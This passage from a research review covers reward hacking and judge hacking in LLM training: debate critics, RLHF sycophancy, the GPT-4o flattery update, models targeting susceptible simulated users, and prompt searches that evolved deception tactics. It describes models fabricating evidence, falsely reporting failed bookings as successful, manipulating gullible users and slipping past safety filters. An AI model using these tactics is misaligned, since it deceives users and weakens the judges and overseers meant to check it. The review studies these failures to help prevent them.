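They think judge hacking is probably the default result of training with debate unless the rules restrain the players. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws. The restraint that worked here was the 150-word limit, but a critic may need more words than that to explain a subtle error, and the judge may then accept a wrong answer that a longer critique would have exposed.

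Finding a suitable limit may also be harder without an answer key. A developer would notice if a critic won nearly every debate, but would find it hard to tell a critic that wins somewhat too often from one that is finding real errors.

### A critic that made the judge reject correct work

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and others (2026), who ran a similar experiment and got a different result. Wells and others trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters on the harder problems in MATH, a standard collection of competition questions, and used a Llama model with eight billion parameters as the judge. They too compared a solver alone, a solver with a critic and a solver rewarded according to the true answers. The critic spoke once in one version of the debate, while a longer version added a reply from the solver and a final response from the critic.

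The solver became more accurate in every set-up. With the Llama judge, the solvers that faced a critic ended up between the lone solver and the one trained on true answers in accuracy, as in the DeepMind study. But the judge's verdicts got worse. In the longer debates, their agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

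The critic had learned to denounce every solution in emotive language, repeating that it was incomplete and fell short of a proof. In the longer debates, it also learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack the solution in the final speech, when the solver could no longer answer. These tactics swayed the Llama judge. When a copy of the debaters' own model served as judge, it was very accurate at the start, but the same problem developed, though more slowly and in a milder form.

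The solver kept improving even though the judge rejected so much good work, which is possible when the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. If it accepts only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, for example, a right answer still earns 0.15 more reward on average, and the solver can learn from that difference.

The false acceptance rate would not have revealed this kind of judge hacking. A critic that persuades the judge to reject everything lowers that rate, so the judge appears to become stricter, whereas the lone solver in DeepMind's experiment raised it. The Matthews coefficient reflects both false acceptances and false rejections. False rejections would also matter to anyone who wanted to use the finished debate to check answers, since the model would be producing better solutions and the judge would be rejecting more of them.

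The evidence is thin. Wells and others showed results from one random seed, so another run might look different. They also spent more effort improving the prompts for debate than the prompts for the lone solver. They offered the results as an illustration rather than a firm comparison of methods.

### Two explanations for the difference

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the difficulty of the task. They say the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, and the judging was also almost as good as it could get. They think Wells and others limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words, to leave room for improvement. DeepMind's policy still had to learn both to solve the problems and to criticise solutions. Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and trained all of their parameters.

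Wells and others blamed the rules of the game. Their critic earned reward only when the judge rejected a solution, received no penalty for false accusations and always spoke last. They expected to see similar behaviour with other models and other problems. As possible remedies, they suggested a large penalty when the solver can show that a criticism is spurious, or closing statements that both sides submit at the same time.

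DeepMind's experience fits this second explanation at least partly. Its critic was also rewarded only for rejection and spoke last in the main set-up, and it dominated the game until Kenton and colleagues shortened its speeches. The rebuttal that helped DeepMind's weakened judge let the solver speak last, whereas the longer debate in the other experiment let the critic speak last again. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show that speaking order made the difference, but either team could easily test this by swapping the order in its own set-up.

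### Selecting answers instead of training

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested the same roles using *best-of-N selection* instead of training. This method keeps whichever of many candidate answers the judge scores highest. Increasing the number of candidates selects more strongly for answers the judge favors, roughly as longer training does.

The group drew 50 solutions to each question from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This makes more than 52,000 texts per question, at a cost of about $500. The judge was a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, and its score was the probability it assigned to the word "yes" when asked if the solution was correct. With a pool this large, the researchers could calculate the effect of selection exactly for the sampled texts. If the candidates are ranked from worst (1) to best (50) by score, the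 chance that best-of-*n* picks the candidate with rank *r* is

(r/50)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/50)ⁿ

With *n* = 10, the top candidate is chosen 18% of the time and one of the top five 65% of the time. The critic's selection instead favours the critiques that leave the solution with the lowest score.

A critic can help a judge rank solutions correctly. In an invented example, a judge working alone scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8, so the wrong one is selected. After reading critiques, the judge lowers the wrong solution to 0.2 and the right one to 0.6. Selection depends only on which score is higher, so the right solution is now selected even though both scores fell.

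Arcadia Alignment tried this on 28 difficult questions in programming, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and formal proofs in the Lean language. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the judge's approval but lowered accuracy, which is judge hacking without any change to the model. On the puzzles, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic generally improved on selection by the judge alone. Adding a rebuttal as well helped on the programming questions and the puzzles but made results worse on the proofs. Giving the solver extra reasoning instead of the additional speeches did not account for the gains on programming and puzzles, but it worked better than debate on the proofs.

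However, accuracy improved about as much when the critic simply followed its instructions as when the researchers selected its most damaging critiques. A follow-up analysis suggested that most of the benefit came from averaging the effect of several ordinary critiques, and that favouring the most hostile ones added little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

One programming example shows that a strong critique can persuade the judge even when part of its argument is wrong. The solution used a formula for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a tree. A weak critique tested the formula on a tree with two branches of length one, miscalculated, and concluded that the formula gave the right answer of 6. The judge put the solution's chance of being correct at 0.59. A stronger critique tested the same tree, said that the right answer was 4, and brought the judge's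 score down to zero. The formula does fail on this tree, but the right answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the end of a branch and then four on average to reach the other end.

These results seem to conflict with DeepMind's preliminary finding that a fixed critic did not help and that the critic had to be trained. Selecting among 50 solutions may be too weak a form of optimisation to show the difference between fixed and trained critics. It can only pick tricks the model already uses on that question, whereas a solver in training can discover a trick that works on every question and practise it until a fixed critic no longer stops it. Arcadia Alignment names this as a limit of its method and says its results do not settle whether optimising the critic helps. Its debaters also could not reason privately, so a critic often listed several false flaws before finding a real one,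 and by then the judge had reason to distrust the critic.

### What sets the pace of judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues write that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy", the model being trained. If this gap in strength is the main cause, a developer could limit hacking by keeping the judge stronger than the policy. In an October 2026 preprint, Wang asks whether the gap itself matters or whether some judges are easier for any model to fool.

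Weakening a judge cannot show whether how easily it is fooled depends on its ability or on its lead over the policy, because weakening it lowers both. Wang trained two small Qwen policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against judges of various sizes and compared pairings for which the two explanations predict different results. He measured each judge's ability by its *AUC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The judge's lead is the log-odds of its AUC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy before training. A judge counts as half fooled when its false acceptance rate has risen halfway from its starting level to 100%.

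| Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Judge's AUC | Steps until half fooled | False acceptance late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen 3B | 2.40 | 0.84 | 26 | 86% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 7B | 1.49 | 0.87 | 90 | 54% |
| 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | 1.76 | 0.74 | 19 | 99% |
| 1.5B | Qwen 3B | 0.99 | 0.81 | 37 | 78% |

The gap between judge and policy did not determine how soon the policy fooled the judge. The 3B judge in the top row had a larger lead over its policy than the 7B judge below it, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner. The bottom two rows show the same pattern, and in both comparisons the judge with the higher AUC took longer to fool.

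Across all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up less deeply fooled (a rank correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation with the judge's lead was weaker, at −0.30, and could easily be zero. But the two correlations were not different enough for Wang to rule out the lead as an explanation. Neither AUC nor the lead was clearly correlated with the speed of hacking. Size alone was a poor guide to a judge's resistance. Among judges with seven or eight billion parameters, one from the Qwen family moved 37% of the way towards accepting every wrong answer, one from the Llama family 67% and one from the OLMo family 85%.

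In the most extreme runs, the 0.5B policy trained against the Qwen 1.5B judge. The judge accepted 68% of the policy's answers to unseen problems before training and practically all of them after 150 steps, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. With the true answers as the reward, the same policy finished at 32% accuracy, so the judge's verdicts caused the fall, not the training recipe.

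In the control, where Wang rewarded the policies on the true answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 percentage points on unseen problems, but no pairing with a judge produced an average gain above four points at any stage. The 0.5B policy made no statistically detectable gain even in the control, so its failure to improve under the better judges may not have been due to the judges.

A developer watching accuracy during training could have missed all this. In one pairing, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 percentage points in 50 steps, while the accuracy of the model's single most likely answer hardly changed. The model had become more likely to give the answers it already gave most often. The same thing happened at first in training on the true answers, so such a rise is not evidence of either learning or hacking.

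Wang's policies persuaded judges by simpler means than DeepMind's lone solver. He examined 220 wrong answers that judges had accepted late in training and found fluent, confident solutions with no hidden commands or strange strings of text. The first error was a wrong approach in 127 of them and an arithmetic slip in 54. In most pairings, the accepted wrong answers were shorter than the rejected ones. Wang's models may have been too small to impersonate a judge, or they may not have needed to, because his judges gave one-word verdicts without reasoning.

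The preprint is also limited to one set of school problems, with only two to four runs per pairing. The 12 pairings share policies and judges, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and he takes responsibility for having checked the results.

Above all, the study hardly tests the situation that worries Kenton and colleagues, in which the policy is more capable than its judge. Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its policy, and it could solve the problems about as well. The results with that judge gave no sign that the gap mattered, but it also came from a different model family. DeepMind's policy outgrew its judge during training, while Wang's policies improved too little to do so. Both explanations could therefore be true. The judge's own ability may determine how easily a comparable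 model fools it, and the gap may become important once the policy is clearly stronger. A direct test would keep one judge fixed and train several policies that all start out much more capable than it.

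## Training on human approval

The judges in the mathematics experiments were language models, which can grade as many answers as training requires. People can't grade that many, so developers who want to train a model on human verdicts usually train a second model to imitate the human judges. This method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), has three steps.

1. People read pairs of answers to the same question and choose the better one in each pair.
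2. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score any answer, with higher scores for answers that people would probably choose.
3. Reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to write answers that score highly. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the model it started as.

The usual reward model assumes that a preference depends only on the difference between two scores. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the chance that people prefer A is

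1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a gap of 0.41 means 60%.

The third step can greatly amplify such a modest preference. Suppose a user mentions a false belief, and the starting model is equally likely to agree with the user or correct them. Raters choose the agreeable answer in 60% of comparisons, so it scores 0.41 higher. The policy that has the highest reward after the penalty multiplies the odds of agreeing by e^(0.41/β), where β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. That policy agrees 60% of the time when β is 1, matching the raters' preference, and 98% of the time when β is 0.1.

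*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Sharma and others examined comparisons used by the AI company Anthropic and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Agreeing with users at the expense of the truth is called *sycophancy*. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) measures it as the rate at which a model agrees with a false belief revealed in the prompt. In theory, according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), training increases sycophancy if the starting model's agreeable answers score higher on average than its other answers. A developer could check this before training by sampling answers and comparing their scores.

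Some ratings may not express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer survey questions without holding an opinion, or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts.

### More approval without more right answers

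A policy can exploit a reward model without fooling anyone, for example by writing a barely readable summary that scores well. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked whether the tricks a policy learns also fool people.

In Wen and colleagues' first task, a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. They trained one version with a reward model based on people's ratings of similar arguments, and another with a reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. In the second task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs for problems from a benchmark called APPS. Its reward depended on passing the two simplest of about 34 tests per problem. They chose this rule because people in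 a pilot study had checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They had three minutes for each question about a story and ten for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They could consult the story, but at roughly 4,000 words it was too long to read in three minutes.

| Task and reward | Change in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | False acceptance rate, before → after |
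|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports a 1.8-point fall for the Chatbot Arena reward. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time.

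Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the increase. The evaluators also tried at least as hard, using the full three minutes on the stories and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). When Wen and colleagues trained the models on the true answers instead, correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell.

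### How the wrong answers won

The story model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. After training, the inventions were more convincing. One question was how redirecting funds to open-access journals would affect publishing. The trained model argued for the wrong answer with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the statistics. The model also picked out genuine passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its arguments contradicted themselves less, and their errors about cause and effect were harder to spot.

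On programming tasks, the trained model wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions, so evaluators gave up reading it and relied on tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but evaluators rejected it because its mistake was easy to see. The trained model also avoided the errors that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

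Wen and colleagues tried to identify the incorrect programs with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. The detector worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

### A failed replication

Wen and colleagues presented these results as the unintended effect of ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this. They examined the code and found that training had cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length, and that the reward models were given none of the story. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question.

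A reward model without access to the story accepts right and wrong answers about equally often if their arguments sound equally good, so the policy can raise its reward only by arguing more persuasively, not by being more accurate. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and prompted the policy to reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They attribute the original reward hacking entirely to the missing text, but their follow-up test doesn't support this. When they cut the stories again while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text prevented the policy from learning to answer correctly, but the older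 model or the original prompting must have contributed to the hacking.

In a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team defend their design. They say many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that a reward model without the story resembles a busy rater who can't check it. They also note that judges in earlier debate experiments couldn't read the story, but in those experiments software verified the quotations, which would have exposed the invented statistics about journals.

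Chandna and colleagues tested their fixes in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human evaluations. In those evaluations, people with the story in front of them did accept many more of the trained model's wrong answers, but the replication casts doubt on whether well-run training would produce such a model. The programming result is less in doubt. Training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues would be surprised if this explained most of the effect.

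Another experiment, in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found a milder version of the same pattern. RLHF increased the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to over 80%. On questions designed to test political neutrality, it also increased problems that a check for false statements would mostly miss: vague qualifiers (by about 9.8%), empty rhetoric (6.1%), unverified claims (4.2%), and misleading but technically true statements (4.1%).

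### When the users are the judges

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions, and the policy has no information about the raters. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are judging replies to their own problems, often after revealing a lot about themselves. Their feedback costs the developer nothing, and training on it could produce replies that suit each user, but it also lets a policy learn which users it can influence.

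Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Their model was a Llama 3 with eight billion parameters that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive or negative feedback, and the model trained on this feedback after each batch of conversations.

At first, every simulated user gave feedback that the policy could exploit. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds in all four kinds of conversation.

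- In talks resembling therapy, users wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs, and the policy learned to encourage them.
- When a booking failed, users gave negative feedback if the policy admitted it. Since they couldn't see the error, the policy learned to say that the booking had succeeded.
- Users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, gave higher ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
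- On political questions, the policy learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user held, however extreme.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic. Only 2% of users rewarded encouragement to do something harmful, and the background information given to the policy described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The other 98% were independent people who rewarded sound advice. The policy learned to encourage harmful actions in the first group and to give the second appropriate advice. It gave opposite advice to two users who differed only in these traits. The policy also learned to target susceptible users when the background information didn't describe them as gullible, as long as something else distinguished them from the other users.

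Larger models, including a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after this kind of training. When the trained model wrote out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the user's situation. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, but they don't treat it as proof of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it arrived at the reply.

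### What the average score hides

A hypothetical chatbot has 1,000 users, 20 of whom are susceptible. Before training, 80% of the ordinary users and 20% of the susceptible ones give a thumbs-up. After training, approval among ordinary users is unchanged, but 90% of the susceptible users approve because the chatbot now encourages their worst ideas. Average approval rises from 78.8% to 80.2%, which looks like a slight improvement. The policy that singles out the 20 scores highest because giving everyone the same bad advice would lose the approval of most users.

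A developer who split the average rating by type of user would still miss the problem, because the susceptible users are now the most satisfied group. Their ratings are sincere but don't show whether the chatbot helped these users reason or took advantage of their dependence on it. Someone would have to read the conversations to find out, but a random sample of 50 would include none from the susceptible group 36% of the time.

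Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the problem. The policy trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as before training. The benchmark questions contain nothing to indicate a susceptible user, so adding more such questions wouldn't help.

### Safeguards that partly failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations did not decline much. But benchmark scores improved, so a developer relying on them would have thought the safeguard was working.

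The second safeguard used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task it made the problem harder to detect. The policy stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged people from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Users would eventually discover that a ticket didn't exist, but they might never suspect that a remark about the weather was a way to avoid admitting an error.

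In the therapy and political conversations, the filter removed most of the openly harmful replies, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that passed. In the booking and advice conversations, the filter often missed the subtler manipulation.

These experiments had no real users, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, especially in the conversations about trying something harmful. They argue that even a small minority of real users behaving this way would be enough for the problem to arise. They also cited Wen's human evaluations as support, but the failed replication has since weakened that evidence. Micah Carroll worked on both the simulated-user experiments and the replication. He and his co-authors still think training on human feedback creates an incentive for models to mislead, but they distinguish paid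 raters from users and say the problem has already occurred in practice with users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the model flattered them, and some of its replies were dangerous. According to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

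OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April 2025, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Three days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* gave more detail. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to ChatGPT's memory of users and to the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

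OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation used for release decisions measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The user trial had measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal that training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to get thumbs-ups by flattery would be expected to do well.

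OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to expert testers, and block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality even when the user data looked good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, though that is still a form of approval, and let users choose among several personalities. Letting users choose respects their autonomy better than inferring their preferences from their clicks. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* criticises OpenAI for not promising to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward.

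The episode is real-world evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy, but both accounts come from OpenAI, which called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI published no comparison of versions trained with and without the new feedback signal, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change the signal caused. Users noticed the flattery within days, but flattery aimed at only 2% of them, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations, might have lasted much longer.

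Sycophancy extended beyond this update. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* cites 2025 studies in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time, or supported both sides of a moral conflict depending on who told the story. These studies tested finished models, so they don't show how much of the sycophancy came from human ratings. If ratings are a major cause, collecting more of them may not help. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that many safety methods rely on repeated human correction, and that each round could push a model further towards agreement.

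### Rewarding answers that people can check

Training can also reward an answer for being easy to verify. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this at OpenAI, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They first trained a model from the GPT-4 family for correctness alone. It became very good at school mathematics problems, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging whether it was correct.

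In the alternative method, a large model, the *prover*, writes solutions and a much smaller one, the *verifier*, scores how convincing they are. The prover is trained to convince the verifier in two roles, with correct solutions as the helpful prover and with wrong ones as the sneaky prover. A solution earns a positive reward only if it fits the role and is more convincing than average for that problem. Convincing solutions that don't fit the role get a negative reward, and unconvincing ones get −1 whether or not they are correct. After each round, a new verifier is trained on solutions labelled right or wrong, including the sneaky prover's latest ones. The verifier therefore becomes harder to fool, while a fixed judge keeps the same weaknesses for the model to exploit.

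Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate, and people judged them faster and more reliably, although no person took part in the training. By the end, the solutions were about as easy for people to check as the starting model's and considerably more accurate, but less accurate than the solutions of the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*.

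People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. This suggests that tricks learned against a small model also work on people, although Kirchner and colleagues warn that this part of the human study may have been flawed. The same model plays both the helpful and sneaky roles, and the researchers suspect that practising the sneaky role made the helpful prover less accurate at the end of each round.

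The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked similarly with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power, but became unstable when the verifier had used only a ten-thousandth. A verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

Making an answer easy to check takes more than a tidy layout. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, short numbered steps did not prevent judge hacking. Kirchner and colleagues' verifier could distinguish clear answers from merely convincing ones because it was trained on labelled answers, and the prover's reward used the same labels. Their method therefore needs an answer key during training, which developers who rely on human approval usually lack. Kirchner and colleagues leave training without an answer key to future work.

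Kirchner and colleagues suggest that developers might avoid the tax by letting a model solve the problem in whatever way works best and then write a separate proof for the reader. The proof would support the reader's autonomy, since they could check the answer themselves, but it would reveal less about how the model found it.

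## Learning what the judge rewards without retraining

A model can come to favour whatever wins without any change to its weights, because its answers also depend on its prompt. The prompt might contain scores for earlier attempts, instructions that an automated search selected for winning debates, or a description of the person the model has to convince.

### Feedback inside a conversation

*In-context reward hacking* is reward hacking that a model learns from the text in its context, without retraining. Alexander Pan and others described it in *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024). In one of their examples, a model revises social media posts to attract more engagement.

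1. The model writes a post.
2. It receives feedback on how engaging the post is.
3. It writes a new version that should do better, with the earlier version and the feedback still in its prompt.
4. The cycle repeats.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, by a separate team (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), summarises the result. Revising the posts for engagement, with simulated rather than real readers, also made them more toxic. The goal covered only engagement, so nothing in the loop discouraged toxicity.

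Their own experiment tested whether a judge inside such a loop stays reliable. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, given a different prompt, scored each draft from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements. Human raters used the same written rubric but saw each essay without the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the edited ones much higher. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. A second copy of the judge, which saw one essay at a time, gave scores close to the human raters', so the inflation came from the shared conversation rather than from how the model scores essays in general.

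Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the author and judge could each see. The gap between the judge's and humans' scores was clear when both saw the same number of rounds, and it widened when that number rose from one to three. When the numbers differed, the gap was not statistically significant. They suspect that two copies of one model with the same context misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, which they took as a sign that stronger models might be less susceptible.

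### Newer models and faulty feedback

Later tests give that hope little support. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four smaller models 184 programming problems. In each problem, they had swapped the expected outputs of two example tests, making both tests wrong. If a program should double its input, the swapped tests might require 10 for an input of 2 and 4 for an input of 5. After each attempt, the model saw one test that its program had failed and could revise the program. Hidden tests, all correct, measured whether the program worked.

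Every model's success rate fell below its starting level. In one case, a program that passed all 16 hidden tests failed most of them after the model changed it to satisfy a wrong example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse from round to round, although it improved steadily when all the tests were correct. GPT-5 would adapt its program to a wrong test and often undo the change when a correct test failed.

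The models seldom cheated in obvious ways, such as writing the test's expected output directly into the program. For most models, the most common error was reinterpreting the problem so that the wrong test made sense. Whether this counts as hacking is debatable, since a programmer who fails an official test may reasonably conclude that she misread the task. But a judge's mistake can still spread to the model's answers this way, even when the model's first answer was right.

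Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied feedback that carries over from earlier conversations. They wrote 40 cases about sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a memory of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In a medical case, the user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. In customer service, a memory that links refunds with good ratings can lead a model to offer refunds that nobody requested.

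GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well in the past over the interests of the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. GPT-5 did so least often and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often. These figures measure how readily a model follows misleading memories, not how often such memories arise in practice, because Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves. They report similar results when they simulated the conversations instead.

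### Searching for prompts that win

An automated search can retain winning tactics by rewriting the instructions a model receives before every debate. The search selects a winning prompt that can be used for many questions, whereas best-of-N selection picks a winning answer to just one.

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) started with 35 short prompts in seven families. The rationality family included "You use logical deduction to win debates", and the deception family included "You lie". Over 20 generations, the prompts competed in debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. In each generation, the search discarded the lower-ranked half of each family and had a language model write variations on the rest. Qwen 2.5 models with 7, 32 or 72 billion parameters served as debaters, judge and prompt writer.

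The researchers ran the search under two scoring rules. Under *persuasion scoring*, a prompt's rating rose when it beat another prompt, whichever answer was correct. Each prompt argued for both answers and spoke both first and second. Under *truth scoring*, two prompts shared a rating that rose when the judge picked the correct answer after their debate. A debater assigned the wrong answer could therefore raise the shared rating by arguing weakly.

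The table shows accuracy on the questions used in the search minus accuracy on new ones, in percentage points. A large positive gap suggests that a prompt suits the search questions but does less well on others.

| Questions in each set | 7B, persuasion / truth | 32B, persuasion / truth | 72B, persuasion / truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.3 / 11.7 | 1.5 / 3.3 | −7.1 / 2.6 |
| 5 | −2.8 / 4.7 | −1.9 / 0.0 | −2.3 / −6.0 |
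| 10 | −1.1 / 4.8 | 0.0 / 2.5 | −0.7 / 2.3 |
| 100 | −0.4 / 0.2 | −0.3 / −1.9 | −0.4 / 2.8 |

Persuasion scoring gave the lower figure in 10 of the 12 conditions. The largest advantage, 13.94 points, occurred with the smallest model and only three training questions and three test questions. With 100 questions in each set, persuasion scoring was 0.6 points ahead for the smallest model, 1.6 behind for the middle-sized one and 3.2 ahead for the largest.

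Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion scoring, which selects prompts without using the correct answers, frequently matched or beat truth scoring in accuracy on new questions. This suggests that rewarding persuasion doesn't always harm accuracy. Persuasion scoring may have done well partly because they measured a prompt's accuracy by having it debate a copy of itself, so general tricks cancelled out, as in Arnesen's experiment. In one run, higher-rated prompts also led to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89, but that run included a family of deliberately inept prompts, which makes a strong correlation easier to obtain.

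The smaller train-test gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because truth scoring can select prompts that did well by chance. Suppose every pair of prompts has a 70% chance of leading the judge to the right answer on any question. About a third of the pairs will get all three training questions right by chance. If the search keeps those pairs, their accuracy will fall from 100% in training to 70% on new questions, even though they are no worse than the others. Persuasion scoring doesn't use the correct answers, so it can't select pairs for getting them right by chance.

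The two searches also gave the prompt writer different instructions. Under persuasion scoring, the researchers asked for prompts "as persuasive as possible", and under truth scoring they asked for pairs that were more truth-seeking. The scoring rule therefore may not explain the whole difference in results.

In one run with the smallest model, rationality prompts led for much of the search, but deception prompts overtook them in the last two generations. Some of the evolved deception prompts instructed the debater to pose as the leading authority and stress a broad consensus. If both sides do this, the judge may still reach the right verdict, but partly because of invented credentials. Reedi and colleagues conclude that persuasion scoring should not be used alone because it can reward deception. They tested one family of models on one reading task, with a judge that never learned from its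 mistakes.

When there is no opponent, a search can succeed with empty text. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that changed a prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of keywords the judge rewarded. The passage raised the explanations' scores but added nothing to their content. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54.

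### Choosing the side the judge prefers

A model may not need scores or a search to learn what a judge rewards if its prompt describes the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) first ran a study that let models choose which side to argue, then compared human and AI judges.

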